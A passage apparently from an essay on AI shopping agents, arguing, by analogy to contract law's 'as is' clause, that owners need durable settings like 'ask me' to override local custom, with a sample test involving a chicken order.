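Finally, owners need a reliable way to opt out of custom. Goetz and Scott point to phrases such as "as is", which have a fixed legal meaning and so let a party escape the usual terms without drafting a clause that might not work. An agent could offer equivalents as settings, such as "no substitutes" or "ask me instead of following local practice". Each setting should stay in force after model updates and however many other owners do the opposite. The company can test this by switching on "ask me", filling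 a test folder with evidence that everyone buys thighs, and sending an order for 50 kg of chicken. The agent passes if it asks which cut.
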